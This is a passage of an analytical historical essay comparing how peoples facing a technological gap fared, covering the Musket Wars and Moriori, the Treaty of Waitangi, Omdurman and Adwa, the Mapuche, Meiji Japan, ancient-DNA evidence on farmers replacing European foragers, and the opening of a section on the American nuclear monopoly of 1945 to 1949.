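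Ngāpuhi's lead helped them get more muskets. Hongi put his captives to work growing potatoes and dressing flax, which he traded for more guns, and some Māori starved while ships' crews bought the food. But the traders had no reason to sell only to Ngāpuhi, since whalers and merchants from several countries were competing for customers, and no government stopped them. In 1831 firearms and related goods made up about two-thirds of the value of Sydney's exports to Māori. Bentley, drawing on earlier research by D. Urlich, reports that Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Toa had a musket for every warrior by 1830, and that several of their rivals were fully armed by 1832. Hepburn-Roper's shipping records show more than 18,000 muskets going to New Zealand during the 1830s, when there were perhaps 100,000 Māori.

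NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* dates Ngāpuhi dominance to 1818–1825. Other tribes redesigned their forts to resist musket fire, and in the late 1820s they beat a series of heavily armed Ngāpuhi expeditions. Joel Polack, a trader who lived in New Zealand in the 1830s, thought people had less to fear from one another now that their strength was equal, and were slower to avenge old grievances.

By then about 20,000 people had died, by Bentley's estimate, and many others had lost their homes for good. But Hongi's armies usually took captives and went home instead of settling on the land, which gave the survivors time to buy guns. Ngāti Whātua, whom he defeated in 1825, were back at Tāmaki by the late 1830s, and Te Arawa still live around Rotorua.

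Historians disagree about how much muskets contributed to the wars. According to NZHistory, Angela Ballara argues that the wars arose from Māori custom and old grievances, and would have happened without muskets. She and James Belich also point out that potatoes did more than muskets to make the killing possible, by feeding armies on long campaigns. Potatoes may well explain why the wars grew so large, but they do less to explain who won, since Ngāpuhi's enemies grew them too.

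### The Chatham Islands

Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, who invaded the Chathams in 1835, had themselves lost out in the Musket Wars. They came from Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, and had moved south under pressure from better-armed neighbours. According to the history agreed by the Crown and Moriori in New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* (2021), about 900 people from the two tribes sailed to the islands on a British ship, having heard that the land was attractive and that Moriori would offer little resistance. Māori accounts put the number of Moriori killed at around 300, or one in six, which implies a population of about 1,800, twice the number of invaders.

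Moriori had no time to arm in the few months after the invaders landed, but they had known about guns for more than forty years. The New Zealand Government's *Moriori Deed of Settlement Historical Claims* records that the crew of a British ship shot dead a man named Tamakaroro in 1791, and that sealers and whalers followed. Moriori could in principle have bought muskets from them, but they had no enemies to use muskets against and little to sell, because the sealers had wiped out the seals. Their ancestor Nunuku had also forbidden killing, and by all accounts they had largely kept his law for centuries.

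In early 1836 Moriori met at Te Awapatiki to decide what to do. Some wanted to fight, but two elders, Torea and Tapata, persuaded them to keep Nunuku's law. The invaders attacked them as soon as they returned to their villages, then enslaved the survivors and forbade them to marry or have children.

The case is therefore a poor test of muskets alone, because Moriori had also decided not to fight. Te Arawa's defeat at Rotorua suggests that Moriori would have lost a battle too, although resistance might have made the invasion harder. It also mattered that the invaders stayed, which denied Moriori the years of recovery that Hongi's victims had after he left.

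Only an outside power, most obviously Britain, could have changed the result. Brett (2015) argues in *'The miserable remnant of this ill-used people'* that contact with Britain and Australia had given the invaders the physical means and the ideas behind the genocide. In 1836 James Busby, the British Resident in New Zealand, warned the authorities in New South Wales that the invasion would probably end in the "extermination or enslavement" of the Moriori, but the authorities did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but did not station an official there until 1855, and Moriori were still petitioning for their freedom in 1862.

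In 1870 the Native Land Court, which the colonial government had set up to decide who owned Māori land, gave more than 97% of the islands to the invaders and their descendants, and less than 3% to Moriori. The court gave particular weight to conquests made before 1840. The Waitangi Tribunal, a modern commission of inquiry, later found that the Crown could and should have secured at least half the land for Moriori. Moriori had no means of making it do so. By 1901 only 31 Moriori were left on the main island, out of a population that had once been at least 2,000.

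### The Treaty of Waitangi

Britain had more reason to bargain with Māori in New Zealand itself. In 1840 about 2,000 Europeans lived among perhaps 80,000 Māori, and most Māori fighting men had muskets. The settlers relied on Māori for food and could not have defended themselves if the chiefs had turned against them. The chiefs wanted to keep trading, and many also wanted someone to control the Europeans already there.

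In the English text of the treaty, the chiefs gave up sovereignty, but in the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they gave the Crown *kawanatanga*, or governorship, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of chiefs over their lands and villages. Both texts gave the Crown the first right to buy any land that Māori wished to sell. The difference over sovereignty did little harm while the governor was too weak to enforce the English version.

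Within twenty years settlers outnumbered Māori. *Soldiers, Scouts & Spies* lists wars in the Bay of Islands, Wellington, Taranaki, Waikato and Tauranga between 1845 and 1864, and describes them all as conflicts over land and sovereignty. At Ōhaeawai in 1845 Māori repelled a British assault on a fort designed to withstand artillery, and at Gate Pā in 1864 about 230 defenders repelled some 1,700 troops after one of the heaviest bombardments of the wars. But Britain could keep more than 10,000 soldiers in the colony, while Māori fighters had to go home to plant crops.

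By the time Māori had caught up with the weapons of 1815, the British army was replacing them, and by the 1860s its troops had rifles and modern breech-loading artillery. Several tribes had chosen a Māori King as a leader to resist land sales. When the official John Gorst visited Waikato in 1862, he found the King's soldiers armed mostly with old Birmingham muskets.

The colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares after the fighting in the 1860s, although it later returned or paid for part of this. The Native Land Court did more damage over time, because it turned communal land into individual shares that were easy to buy. In 1877 the chief justice, James Prendergast, called the treaty "a simple nullity" as far as it ceded sovereignty. By 1891, half a century after the signing, Māori owned about 11 million of the country's 66 million acres.

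That was a far larger share than Moriori had, but it is hard to say how much of it Māori owed to the treaty, because their numbers and forts had also slowed the settlers. The treaty had by then failed as a promise that Māori would keep their land for as long as they wished.

The Treaty of Waitangi became useful to Māori again much later. Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 and in 1985 let it investigate claims going back to 1840. In 1987 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government could not transfer large amounts of public land to state-owned companies without protecting Māori claims. For the first time in over a century, Māori could delay something the government badly wanted, and they soon obtained negotiated settlements. Waikato-Tainui, whose land the government had confiscated in the 1860s, settled in 1995 for NZ$170 million, although the tribe had estimated its losses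 at about NZ$12 billion.

Moriori signed their own settlement in February 2020, which included an apology, an agreed history and NZ$18 million (RNZ, *Moriori Treaty settlement signed*, 2020). The law enacting it makes the settlement of their historical claims against the Crown final, but it did not end the dispute over the islands. Mathieson (2026), in *Tribe accuses New Zealand crown of bias over Indigenous land claims*, reports that the Moriori trust went to court over the Crown's dealings with Ngāti Mutunga, who have their own claim there, and that the case was going to the Court of Appeal.

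### Steamers, quinine and machine guns

Africans had far more guns than Māori did. Bentley cites an estimate that Birmingham had sent 13 million trade muskets to the coasts of Africa by 1900, and Liège, in Belgium, another three million. Yet European states took most of the continent in the roughly thirty years after 1880.

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argued that Europeans had had reasons to want African land and trade for centuries, but that until the middle of the nineteenth century conquering the interior took too many lives and too much money. Industrial technology reduced both. In his account, steamers and quinine first let Europeans get into the interior, new guns let them conquer it, and telegraphs, railways and steamship lines let them govern it and profit from it.

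Steamers extended the reach of naval guns beyond the coast, their limit in Albuquerque's day. A shallow-draft iron steamer could go up a river against the current while towing sailing ships. In Headrick's main example, British steamers helped take a fleet up the Yangtze in 1842 and threaten Nanjing. The Chinese government, which had restricted the Portuguese for three centuries, gave in within weeks.

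Steamers were of little use in tropical Africa while their crews kept dying. Only nine of the 48 Europeans on an 1832 expedition up the Niger survived, and most of the others died of fever. Philip Curtin, a historian of disease, found that nearly half the British soldiers in Sierra Leone died each year between 1817 and 1836. Quinine, a drug from the bark of a South American tree, prevents or weakens attacks of malaria. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* spent almost four months on the Niger with a crew who took quinine every day, and all the Europeans aboard came back alive.

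Quinine deprived many Africans of a defence rather than giving Europeans a new weapon. Malaria had protected these Africans against Europeans without any organised effort, since adults who had survived it as children had some resistance. Quinine reduced the losses that the stronger side could expect from war, and so worsened the terms that Africans could negotiate.

In 1850 a European soldier and an African one might both have had a muzzle-loading musket, which a village blacksmith could mend. By 1890 the European had a breech-loading rifle that he could fire many times a minute while lying down, and the Maxim gun, invented in 1884, fired about 600 rounds a minute. These weapons made the sixteen million muskets obsolete soon after Africans had acquired them. Blacksmiths could not make steel barrels or brass cartridges in any quantity. Samori Touré, who fought the French in West Africa for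 sixteen years, had smiths who copied French rifles by hand, but they could never make enough.

Headrick's argument about quinine is weaker for wars than for exploration. William Cohen, a historian of French colonialism, showed that French commanders often used the drug badly or not at all. France won its 1895 war in Madagascar even though more than 5,000 of its soldiers died of disease, compared with 25 in combat. Conquest was easier to approve when few soldiers were expected to die, but a government that wanted a place enough could still accept heavy losses. In a later book, *Power over Peoples* (2010), Headrick put more weight on failures and argued that a technology that gave Europeans an advantage in one environment might help little in another.

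### Omdurman and Adwa

Two battles in north-east Africa, thirty months apart, had opposite results. At Adwa in 1896, an Ethiopian army destroyed an Italian one. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian force destroyed the army of the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of the Sudan since 1885.

The Mahdists had beaten troops with modern weapons before. Their movement began as a revolt against Egyptian rule, and in 1883 they wiped out an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men under a British officer, William Hicks, and took its rifles and cannon. They were still using many of the same guns at Omdurman fifteen years later. They had perhaps 15,000 rifles there, many of them worn out, and their homemade ammunition was poor. Egypt and Britain held the Sudan's main Red Sea port, and no European government would defy them to supply the Mahdists.

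General Herbert Kitchener took more than two years to reach Omdurman. His engineers laid a railway across the Nubian Desert to bypass a bend in the Nile, and carried gunboats in pieces by rail. On 2 September 1898 he had about 26,000 men, two-thirds of them Egyptian or Sudanese, along with artillery, more than forty machine guns and ten gunboats. About 52,000 Mahdists attacked across an open plain in daylight, and almost none of them reached his lines. They had nearly 11,000 killed and perhaps 16,000 wounded, while Kitchener's force had 48 killed and about 400 wounded.

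The Mahdists' ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, had rejected a proposal to attack at night, when Kitchener's guns would have been much less effective. A night attack might have inflicted heavy losses on the British, but they could have sent another army. After the battle, no one offered the Mahdists terms. In January 1899 Britain and Egypt signed a treaty to govern the Sudan jointly. Like the Berlin Conference's General Act, it gave the people living there no say.

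Ethiopia had many suppliers. By the time Menelik II became emperor in 1889, he had been buying guns for years, mostly through French traders on the coast. Italy also armed him, hoping to make him a client. The Italian text of the Treaty of Wuchale, signed in 1889, obliged Menelik to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. When European governments agreed in Brussels in 1890 to restrict sales of modern firearms to much of Africa, Italy had Ethiopia admitted to the agreement, which let Menelik keep importing them legally. He renounced the Treaty of Wuchale in 1893, by which time he had a large stock of rifles.

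On 1 March 1896 General Oreste Baratieri advanced on Menelik's camp near Adwa with about 17,700 men, including several thousand Eritreans. His columns marched through mountains at night with a bad map and lost touch with one another. Menelik had around 100,000 men, most of them with firearms, and about forty pieces of artillery, some of it quick-firing. His army overwhelmed the columns one after another. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died and about 3,000 became prisoners. Estimates of the Ethiopian dead range from 4,000 to 7,000.

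The Italian government fell within days. In October Italy signed the Treaty of Addis Ababa, which cancelled the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia as fully independent. Menelik still held many of the prisoners, and Italy could not be sure of keeping its colony of Eritrea if the war went on. But his army was short of food, and he chose not to invade Eritrea, which stayed Italian.

Access to weapons was only one of the differences between Omdurman and Adwa. The Mahdists outnumbered their enemy by two to one, and the Ethiopians by more than five to one. The Mahdists attacked over flat ground beside a river full of gunboats, whereas the Ethiopians caught a scattered army in the mountains. Britain was also far richer than Italy and could more easily have tried again after a defeat. If the Mahdists and Ethiopians had exchanged arsenals, Kitchener would probably have lost many more men, and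 Menelik might well have lost the battle, but it is hard to conclude more than that.

Menelik's other wars are a better comparison because they involved the same army in the same years. He used his rifles to conquer the kingdoms to his south, including Wolayta in 1894 and Kaffa in 1897. Kaffa, which had only a few hundred guns, fell in less than a year, and its king spent most of the rest of his life as Menelik's prisoner. The south's ivory, coffee and slaves then helped to pay for more rifles, much as Hongi's captives had. The conquered peoples could not match Ethiopia on the battlefield as Ethiopia had matched Italy, and they got no settlement comparable to the Treaty of Addis Ababa.

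That treaty held for 39 years. When Italy invaded again in 1935, it had aircraft and mustard gas, and Ethiopia had almost no means of countering either. Britain and France had stopped arms sales to both sides, which hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy made its own weapons. The emperor, Haile Selassie, fled the following May and returned in 1941 with the help of British troops.

### The Mapuche

When the Spanish invaded southern Chile in the 1540s, they fought the Mapuche with the horses and steel that had worked so well in Peru. At first these worked in Chile too. But a young Mapuche named Lautaro, who had been a groom to the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, learned how the Spaniards fought and what their horses could not do. In 1553 he led an army that killed Valdivia. Within a few decades the Mapuche had their own cavalry, and they didn't need a foreign supplier because they could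 breed the horses they stole.

In 1598 the Mapuche killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who as a young officer had captured the last ruler of Vilcabamba. By 1604 they had destroyed every Spanish town on the mainland south of the Biobío River or forced the Spaniards to abandon it. The Mapuche had no capital to besiege and no emperor whose capture would make everyone else obey. Spain had to keep a permanent army on the frontier, paid for with silver from Peru, in return for territory that yielded little.

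At Quilín in January 1641, the governor of Chile and a large gathering of Mapuche leaders agreed on peace. Spain accepted that the land south of the Biobío belonged to the Mapuche, who promised to return captives, admit missionaries and treat Spain's enemies as their own. The last promise mattered to the Spaniards because they feared that the Dutch would find allies there. Neither side kept the agreement perfectly. Spanish slave raids provoked a great rising in 1655, and the two sides had to hold many more such meetings, but the frontier lasted more than two centuries.

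Independent Chile conquered the Mapuche between 1861 and 1883, using forts, the telegraph, railways and repeating rifles, and left them with about a twentieth of their land. Horses had helped the Mapuche match the Spanish forces of 1600, but were not enough against an industrial army that also had many more settlers behind it.

### Japan

When Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy entered the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, in July 1853, the Japanese had been making guns for three centuries. But they had nothing to match his steam warships, and the government knew what such ships had done to China. It signed a first treaty in 1854 and, in 1858, commercial treaties with the United States, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France. These opened several ports, fixed Japan's tariffs, and let foreigners accused of crimes in Japan be tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese judges.

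The treaties were unequal, but Japan won some concessions. The American treaty banned the sale of opium, and foreigners could not own land or travel freely beyond the ports. The Western powers mainly wanted trade, each was wary of letting another take control, and conquering a country of some thirty million people would have cost far more than the trade was worth.

Japan then bought ships and guns from several countries while it learned to make its own. After a new government took power in 1868, it conscripted an army, built railways and shipyards, and wrote legal codes modeled on European ones. In July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan from 1899, and the other treaty powers followed. Japan recovered full control of its tariffs in 1911.

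Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan just days before Japan's war with China began, so Japan's victories over China and later Russia cannot explain the treaty. In return, Japan opened its interior, where foreign merchants wanted to live and trade but the old treaties had not let them. Legal reform had removed Britain's stated reason for keeping its courts, and a strong navy made Japan a more useful partner. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Japan had by then used gunboats to force an unequal treaty on Korea, in 1876, as Perry had done to Japan.

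### Terrain, strong states and rival suppliers

In these cases, every people that obtained terms it could accept for a generation had a source of weapons that its enemy could not cut off. Māori bought from competing traders, Ethiopia from France and even Italy, and Japan from almost everyone, while the Mapuche bred their own horses. Moriori and the Mahdists had no such source. Rivalry among suppliers seems to have mattered a great deal, since a seller who refused would have lost business to another. Ethiopia lost its independence in 1936, when it could no longer rely on that rivalry for weapons.

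Access to modern weapons was not enough to prevent conquest. The West African kingdom of Dahomey bought modern rifles and some artillery from German traders, and France still conquered it between 1892 and 1894. Samori Touré bought rifles through the British colony of Sierra Leone until officials there cut him off. Including such cases makes the pattern much less clear, and the comparisons in this section are among the best known because their outcomes differed so much.

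Access to muskets may also be a proxy for other advantages, since a people needed a harbour, goods to sell and leaders who could organise the buying. Ngāpuhi had all three before they had many muskets.

Strong states did not do consistently better. Ethiopia and Japan could raise large armies and negotiate as a single government, but so could the Incas, whose government stopped acting when Pizarro seized their ruler. The Mapuche did well partly because they had no single ruler to capture. A central state seems to help a people that already has enough weapons to avoid a quick defeat, and to make things worse for one that does not.

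Mountains helped Ethiopia and the Inca state at Vilcabamba, but Madagascar's highland capital fell within a year of the French landing. Distance and rough ground mostly made invasion harder and slower. The delay could give defenders time to arm, but remoteness did not help Moriori, because it had also kept them away from the musket trade.

The length of a technological lead predicts settlement terms less well than one might expect. Japan needed about forty years to match Western navies and kept its independence, while Hongi's much shorter lead was enough for his forces to kill or enslave thousands of people. The outcomes differed largely because the stronger sides wanted different things. The Western powers wanted trade, which required the cooperation of Japanese merchants and officials. The invaders of the Chathams wanted land and forced labour, which they could take without the inhabitants'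 cooperation.

| Weaker side | Length of the lead | Access to the weapons | What it could withhold | Terms it obtained |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Southern Māori against Ngāpuhi, from 1818 | About 7 years of dominance, and 12 to 14 until rivals were fully armed | Good, from competing traders | Little at first, later an easy victory | No general treaty, though some peoples regained their land |
| Moriori, 1835 | Never closed | Almost none | Nothing the invaders could not take | None, and under 3% of the land in 1870; an apology and NZ$18 million in 2020 |
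| Māori against Britain, 1840 | Short for muskets, but wide again by the 1860s | Good for muskets, poor for modern rifles and artillery | Land, food and the settlers' safety | The Treaty of Waitangi, but only a sixth of the land by 1891 |
| Ethiopia, 1896 | Small by 1896, wide again by 1935 | Good, from rival European powers | Prisoners and the safety of Eritrea | Recognised independence, which lasted until 1936 |
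| Kaffa against Ethiopia, 1897 | Never closed | A few hundred guns | Very little | None |
| Mahdist Sudan, 1898 | At least 15 years and growing | Captured older rifles, no outside supplier | Little once the railway was built | None |
| Mapuche, 1641 | A few decades for horses | Captured and bred their own | Peace on the frontier, captives and help against the Dutch | Land south of the Biobío, until 1861–1883 |
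| Japan, 1858 | About 40 years for modern warships | Good, and later made its own | Trade and access to the interior | Unequal treaties, revised from 1894 and fully ended in 1911 |

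## Ancient DNA on farming and the replacement of hunter-gatherers

Farming may be the most complete case of a technology whose arrival decided the outcome. Between about 6500 and 4000 BC, farmers whose ancestors came from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, spread across Europe. They mixed with the hunter-gatherers, or foragers, already living there, but *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting change in ancestry at 70% to 100%.

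In much of Europe, few foragers seem to have taken up farming in time to leave many descendants, even though some had farming neighbours for a thousand years. They needed seed, livestock and someone to learn from, which should have made farming easier to copy than a Maxim gun.

### Estimating ancestry from old bones

Geneticists drill powder from a tooth or from the dense bone around the inner ear, extract the surviving DNA, and often read it at about 1.2 million positions where people commonly differ. They then compare it with DNA from groups the person may have descended from. For the first European farmers, these are usually early farmers from around the Aegean and earlier foragers from western Europe.

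Suppose 80% of the Aegean farmers' chromosomes carry a certain variant, compared with 20% of the foragers'. If 65% of a later population's chromosomes carry it, the simplest explanation is that three-quarters of that population's ancestry came from the farmers, since 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65. A single variant is weak evidence because frequencies also drift by chance, so a widely used program called qpAdm combines hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. It measures how closely the later population is related to a set of more distant peoples, then finds the mix of sources that best reproduces those relationships. If no mix fits, the researchers have probably chosen the wrong sources.

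DNA can also show when the groups mixed. The stretches of chromosome inherited from each group get shorter over the generations, so shorter stretches mean that the groups mixed longer ago. Comparing the Y chromosome, which men inherit from their fathers, with mitochondrial DNA, which everyone inherits from their mothers, can show whether the people who joined a population from outside were mostly men or mostly women.

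### Britain and Denmark

Farming reached Britain around 4000 BC, a thousand years after it reached the nearest parts of the continent. *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace, Diekmann and colleagues, 2019) compared six British foragers with 67 people from the farming period that followed. On average, about 74% of the later group's ancestry came from Aegean farmers, and nobody had less than 56%.

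The remaining quarter of the British farmers' ancestry also came mostly from foragers on the continent. Their closest relatives, the early farmers of Iberia, already had some forager ancestry, and the British farmers had only about ten percentage points more. Brace and colleagues found only two people, both in western Scotland, whose forager ancestry was recent enough that the mixing probably happened in Britain. Their forager ancestors had lived roughly four generations earlier. Forager ancestry did not recover later in Britain, whereas *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* (2022) reports that it rose from about 9% to 20% in Iberia.

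Britain may have had few foragers. Brace and colleagues also suggest that the farmers had by then spent two thousand years learning to farm in northern and western Europe. If so, the British foragers faced better farming methods than those that had stopped at the Channel, much as Māori who had acquired muskets later faced rifles. A sample of six foragers spread over more than four thousand years is too small to tell the two explanations apart.

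In Denmark too, the farming frontier did not move for more than a thousand years. The type of axe the foragers had suggests they traded with farmers south of the Baltic. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, found hardly any genetic change among these foragers over some 4,500 years. Then, soon after 4000 BC, ancestry and diet changed abruptly, and pollen from a lake bed shows that the newcomers cleared the old forest.

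The new farmers had more forager ancestry than most in Europe, between 10% and 35%, but they had acquired most of it before they reached Denmark. Only some of them had ancestry from Denmark's own foragers, at levels below about 10%, and these were mainly people who lived at least five centuries after the first farmers arrived. Some foragers had therefore probably survived as separate groups for a long time. Dragsholm Man, a local, had forager ancestry but ate a farmer's diet and was buried with farmers' goods. Allentoft and colleagues say they do not know how the rest of the foragers disappeared.

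The first farmers had been in Denmark for only about a thousand years when people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea arrived. Steppe groups contributed between 60% and 85% of the later population's ancestry, and Scandinavia's earlier farmers contributed 3% to 18%. Farming continued, so its arrival had permanently changed how people in Denmark lived even though the population that introduced it was largely replaced.

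### Outnumbering without a battle

Farmers seem to have had more children than hunter-gatherers. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) describes a comparison of 200 cemeteries suggesting that births per woman in the Levant rose from about 4.5 to 10. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014), Downey, Bocaege and colleagues found that the proportion of young skeletons and the number of radiocarbon dates, a rough guide to population size, both grew faster after farming arrived. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* (2016) gives the usual estimate of early population growth as 1% to 2% a year. Deaths later caught up with births, as settled life brought new diseases, a poorer diet and harder work.

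Even at the lower figure, farmers could replace a foraging population. Suppose 1,000 farmers move into a region with 10,000 foragers. The farming population grows by 1% a year and the foraging population by 0.1%, and the two groups never fight or intermarry.

| Years after arrival | Farmers | Foragers | Farmers' share of the population |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 2,700 | 11,100 | 20% |
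| 257 | 12,900 | 12,900 | 50% |
| 500 | 144,800 | 16,500 | 90% |

If there are R foragers for each farmer at the start, and f and h are the yearly growth rates of farmers and foragers, the two groups are equal in number after

t = ln(R) / [ln(1 + f) − ln(1 + h)]

years. The same arithmetic applies to economies that grow at different rates. A geneticist who sampled this region after 500 years would find about 10% local ancestry and might suspect a catastrophe, although there would be more foragers than ever.

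In reality, farmers would have cleared some of the foragers' hunting grounds. If the number of foragers instead shrank by 0.5% a year, or one person a year in a group of 200, the farmers would outnumber them after about 154 years. After 500 years, about 800 foragers would be left, or 0.6% of the population.

Bargaining theory suggests why the foragers might not have fought while they still could. At the start of the example, they outnumber the farmers ten to one and could probably drive them out. But in the version in the table, the farmers' share of the population always rises by less than a quarter of a percentage point a year, so the foragers lose little by waiting another year. A stronger side can take territory in a similar way, through many small demands, none of which is worth a war. An agreement to stop expanding would also have been hard to enforce. The United States could not keep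 its settlers off Native land in the 1780s, and early farmers probably had no authority that could stop a household from clearing the next piece of forest.

Fixed growth rates can't continue for ever because land runs out. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, use a model of competing species to allow for this. If H is the number of foragers and F the number of farmers, the yearly changes are

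Foragers: aH(1 − H/K) − dHF

Farmers: bF(1 − F/L) + s(dHF) − eHF

Here a and b are growth rates (b includes further immigration), and K and L are the numbers of foragers and farmers the land can support. Contact between the groups removes foragers at rate d and farmers at rate e, and s is the proportion of lost foragers who become farmers.

Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues fitted the model to radiocarbon dates from three regions. In eastern Iberia, farmers outnumbered foragers after about 175 years, and the foragers disappeared after about 341. The figures were 458 and 735 years in Denmark, and 417 and 523 on the Japanese island of Kyushu. In more than half of the simulations that fitted Denmark, some foragers remained at the end, which agrees with the late mixing in the DNA. But each region had only 58 to 102 dates, and the researchers considered only outcomes in which the farmers survived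 and the foragers did not. Their method can therefore estimate how fast farmers took over, but not whether they were bound to. The loss rate d also combines deaths from disease and violence with lost hunting grounds and people moving away.

### Disease, violence and intermarriage

Disease is the hardest of these causes to assess. Farmers lived close together and alongside animals, so they may have infected foragers with unfamiliar illnesses, as Europeans later did in the Americas. Nothing in the British or Danish genomes shows that this happened when farming arrived. There is better evidence of plague in northern Europe around the time of the steppe migrations, a thousand years later.

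Early farmers were capable of mass killing. *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma* (2018) describes a grave at Halberstadt in Germany where nearly all the dead were adult men from elsewhere, killed by blows to the back of the head. Other massacres from the same period, between about 5600 and 4900 BC, wiped out farming communities. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) connects the growth of warfare with increasing competition and inequality. These graves are weak evidence that farmers exterminated foragers, because many of the known victims were farmers themselves.

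Intermarriage with farmers and learning to farm would have preserved forager ancestry, but both seem to have been rare. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated individual farmers and foragers moving, having children and dying on a map of Europe. They assumed land could support far more farmers than foragers (twenty times as many in the simplest version) and set how far people moved so that farming advanced by about 1 km a year, as radiocarbon dates suggest. They then varied how often foragers took up farming until the simulated ancestry matched that of 618 ancient people.

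In the best-fitting simulations, about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming each year at the edge of the expansion. Fewer than 3% of matings were between farmers and foragers. Both figures are upper limits, because each came from a simulation that attributed all the surviving forager ancestry to either conversion or mating alone.

Small changes in how often foragers learned to farm made a large difference in the model. At three conversions per thousand farmers instead of one, farmer ancestry fell below half across most of a simplified map, probably because converts' children multiplied as fast as other farmers' and moved on with the frontier. At five per thousand, farmer ancestry no longer spread across Europe, although farming still advanced mainly because farmers had children and moved. So the foragers' descendants could have kept most of the continent if slightly more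 foragers had taken up farming. The model does not show whether foragers refused to learn or farmers refused to teach them. LaPolice and colleagues add that some converts may have been forced to farm.

### Where forager ancestry lasted

Olalde and colleagues studied 112 people who lived between 8500 and 1700 BC in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, in what are now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. About half of this population's ancestry still came from foragers some three thousand years after the forager share had fallen much lower in most of Europe.

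These people adopted some farming but continued to hunt, fish and gather. Most of the farmer ancestry seems to have come through women. All 43 men tested from the earlier farming periods had Y chromosomes typical of foragers, while 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages probably came from farmers. The farmers to the south preferred dry, fertile soil. The wetlands were poor for their crops but rich in fish and game. The two ways of life continued side by side until some time after 2500 BC, when newcomers with steppe ancestry replaced at least 82% of the local ancestry. People from the same region, or their close relatives, then replaced at least 90% of the ancestry of Britain's farmers.

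Foragers in North Africa kept even more of their ancestry. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025), in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, analysed nine people from Tunisia and Algeria. European farmers reached the area by about 5000 BC but contributed less than 20% of each person's ancestry. At one Tunisian site, people kept sheep, goats and cattle but grew no crops. Lipson and colleagues suggest that few farmers came, the land suited them less, and the local population was larger and more resilient than in Europe. In Morocco, where some early farmers had about 80% European ancestry, *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* (2023) proposes that migrants introduced farming and local groups quickly adopted it. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* (2023) reports that the same population continued along the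 lower Dnipro in Ukraine for 4,000 years, through the end of the Neolithic.

Who farmed first therefore predicts whose descendants populated Britain and Denmark, but not the Dutch wetlands or Tunisia. Farming's advantage depended on the land, as did that of steamers and horses. Foragers also did better where they could adopt the useful parts of farming while keeping a good supply of wild food.

### Killed, absorbed or outnumbered

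Genes cannot show whether different terms could have saved the foragers, because agreements leave no trace in DNA. Foragers and farmers may have agreed on who could use which valley and kept to that for generations. The thousand-year halt south of Denmark could reflect such an agreement, but Allentoft and colleagues mention other possibilities, including dense forager settlement, experience of armed conflict and a climate not yet suitable for crops.

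A change in ancestry also does not show what happened to the earlier population. A population that is 90% descended from newcomers could result from a massacre, an epidemic, emigration, or five centuries of slightly larger families among the newcomers. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* (Armit and Reich, 2021) proposes two different social explanations for the later replacement of Britain's farmers, both meant to account for the same genetic evidence. Without written accounts of the Chatham Islands, DNA might show that the Moriori declined, but not that they chose to keep Nunuku's law or that the invaders forbade them to have children.

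The same problem affects cases where ancestry survived. The farmers' daughters who joined communities on the Rhine and Meuse may have married under an alliance between the two groups, moved by choice, or been taken captive. Dragsholm Man may have chosen a better life or had no other way to eat. If he chose it freely, he was not a loser in the sense used here, even though his people's ancestry nearly vanished.

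## Archives on the American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Thousands of pages of war plans, estimates and minutes survive from the American nuclear monopoly, many of them now declassified. Unlike ancient DNA, these records can show which options people considered and rejected. From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had an atomic bomb. Even so, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

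### Few bombs and few aircraft to carry them

Senator Brien McMahon asked in a 1949 speech whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints part of the speech. The answer is now in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

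| Year | American bombs | Combined explosive power (kilotons) |
|--|--|--|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. In April 1947 it probably had parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Putting one together took 39 men more than two days. Most of the wartime specialists had gone home, and the army was still training people to replace them.

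The bombs were too big for ordinary bombers. By the end of Strategic Air Command's first year, the air force had adapted only 23 B-29s to carry them, and about fifteen months later it had only 35. The work was fairly simple, but mechanics could wait six months for a security clearance. The new B-45 bomber could not hold the bomb because nobody had been allowed to tell its makers the bomb's size. Crews also had too little practice. In a 1946 test at Bikini Atoll, the bomb missed its target ship by several hundred metres in clear weather and without enemy fire.

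### Plans that began with the loss of Europe

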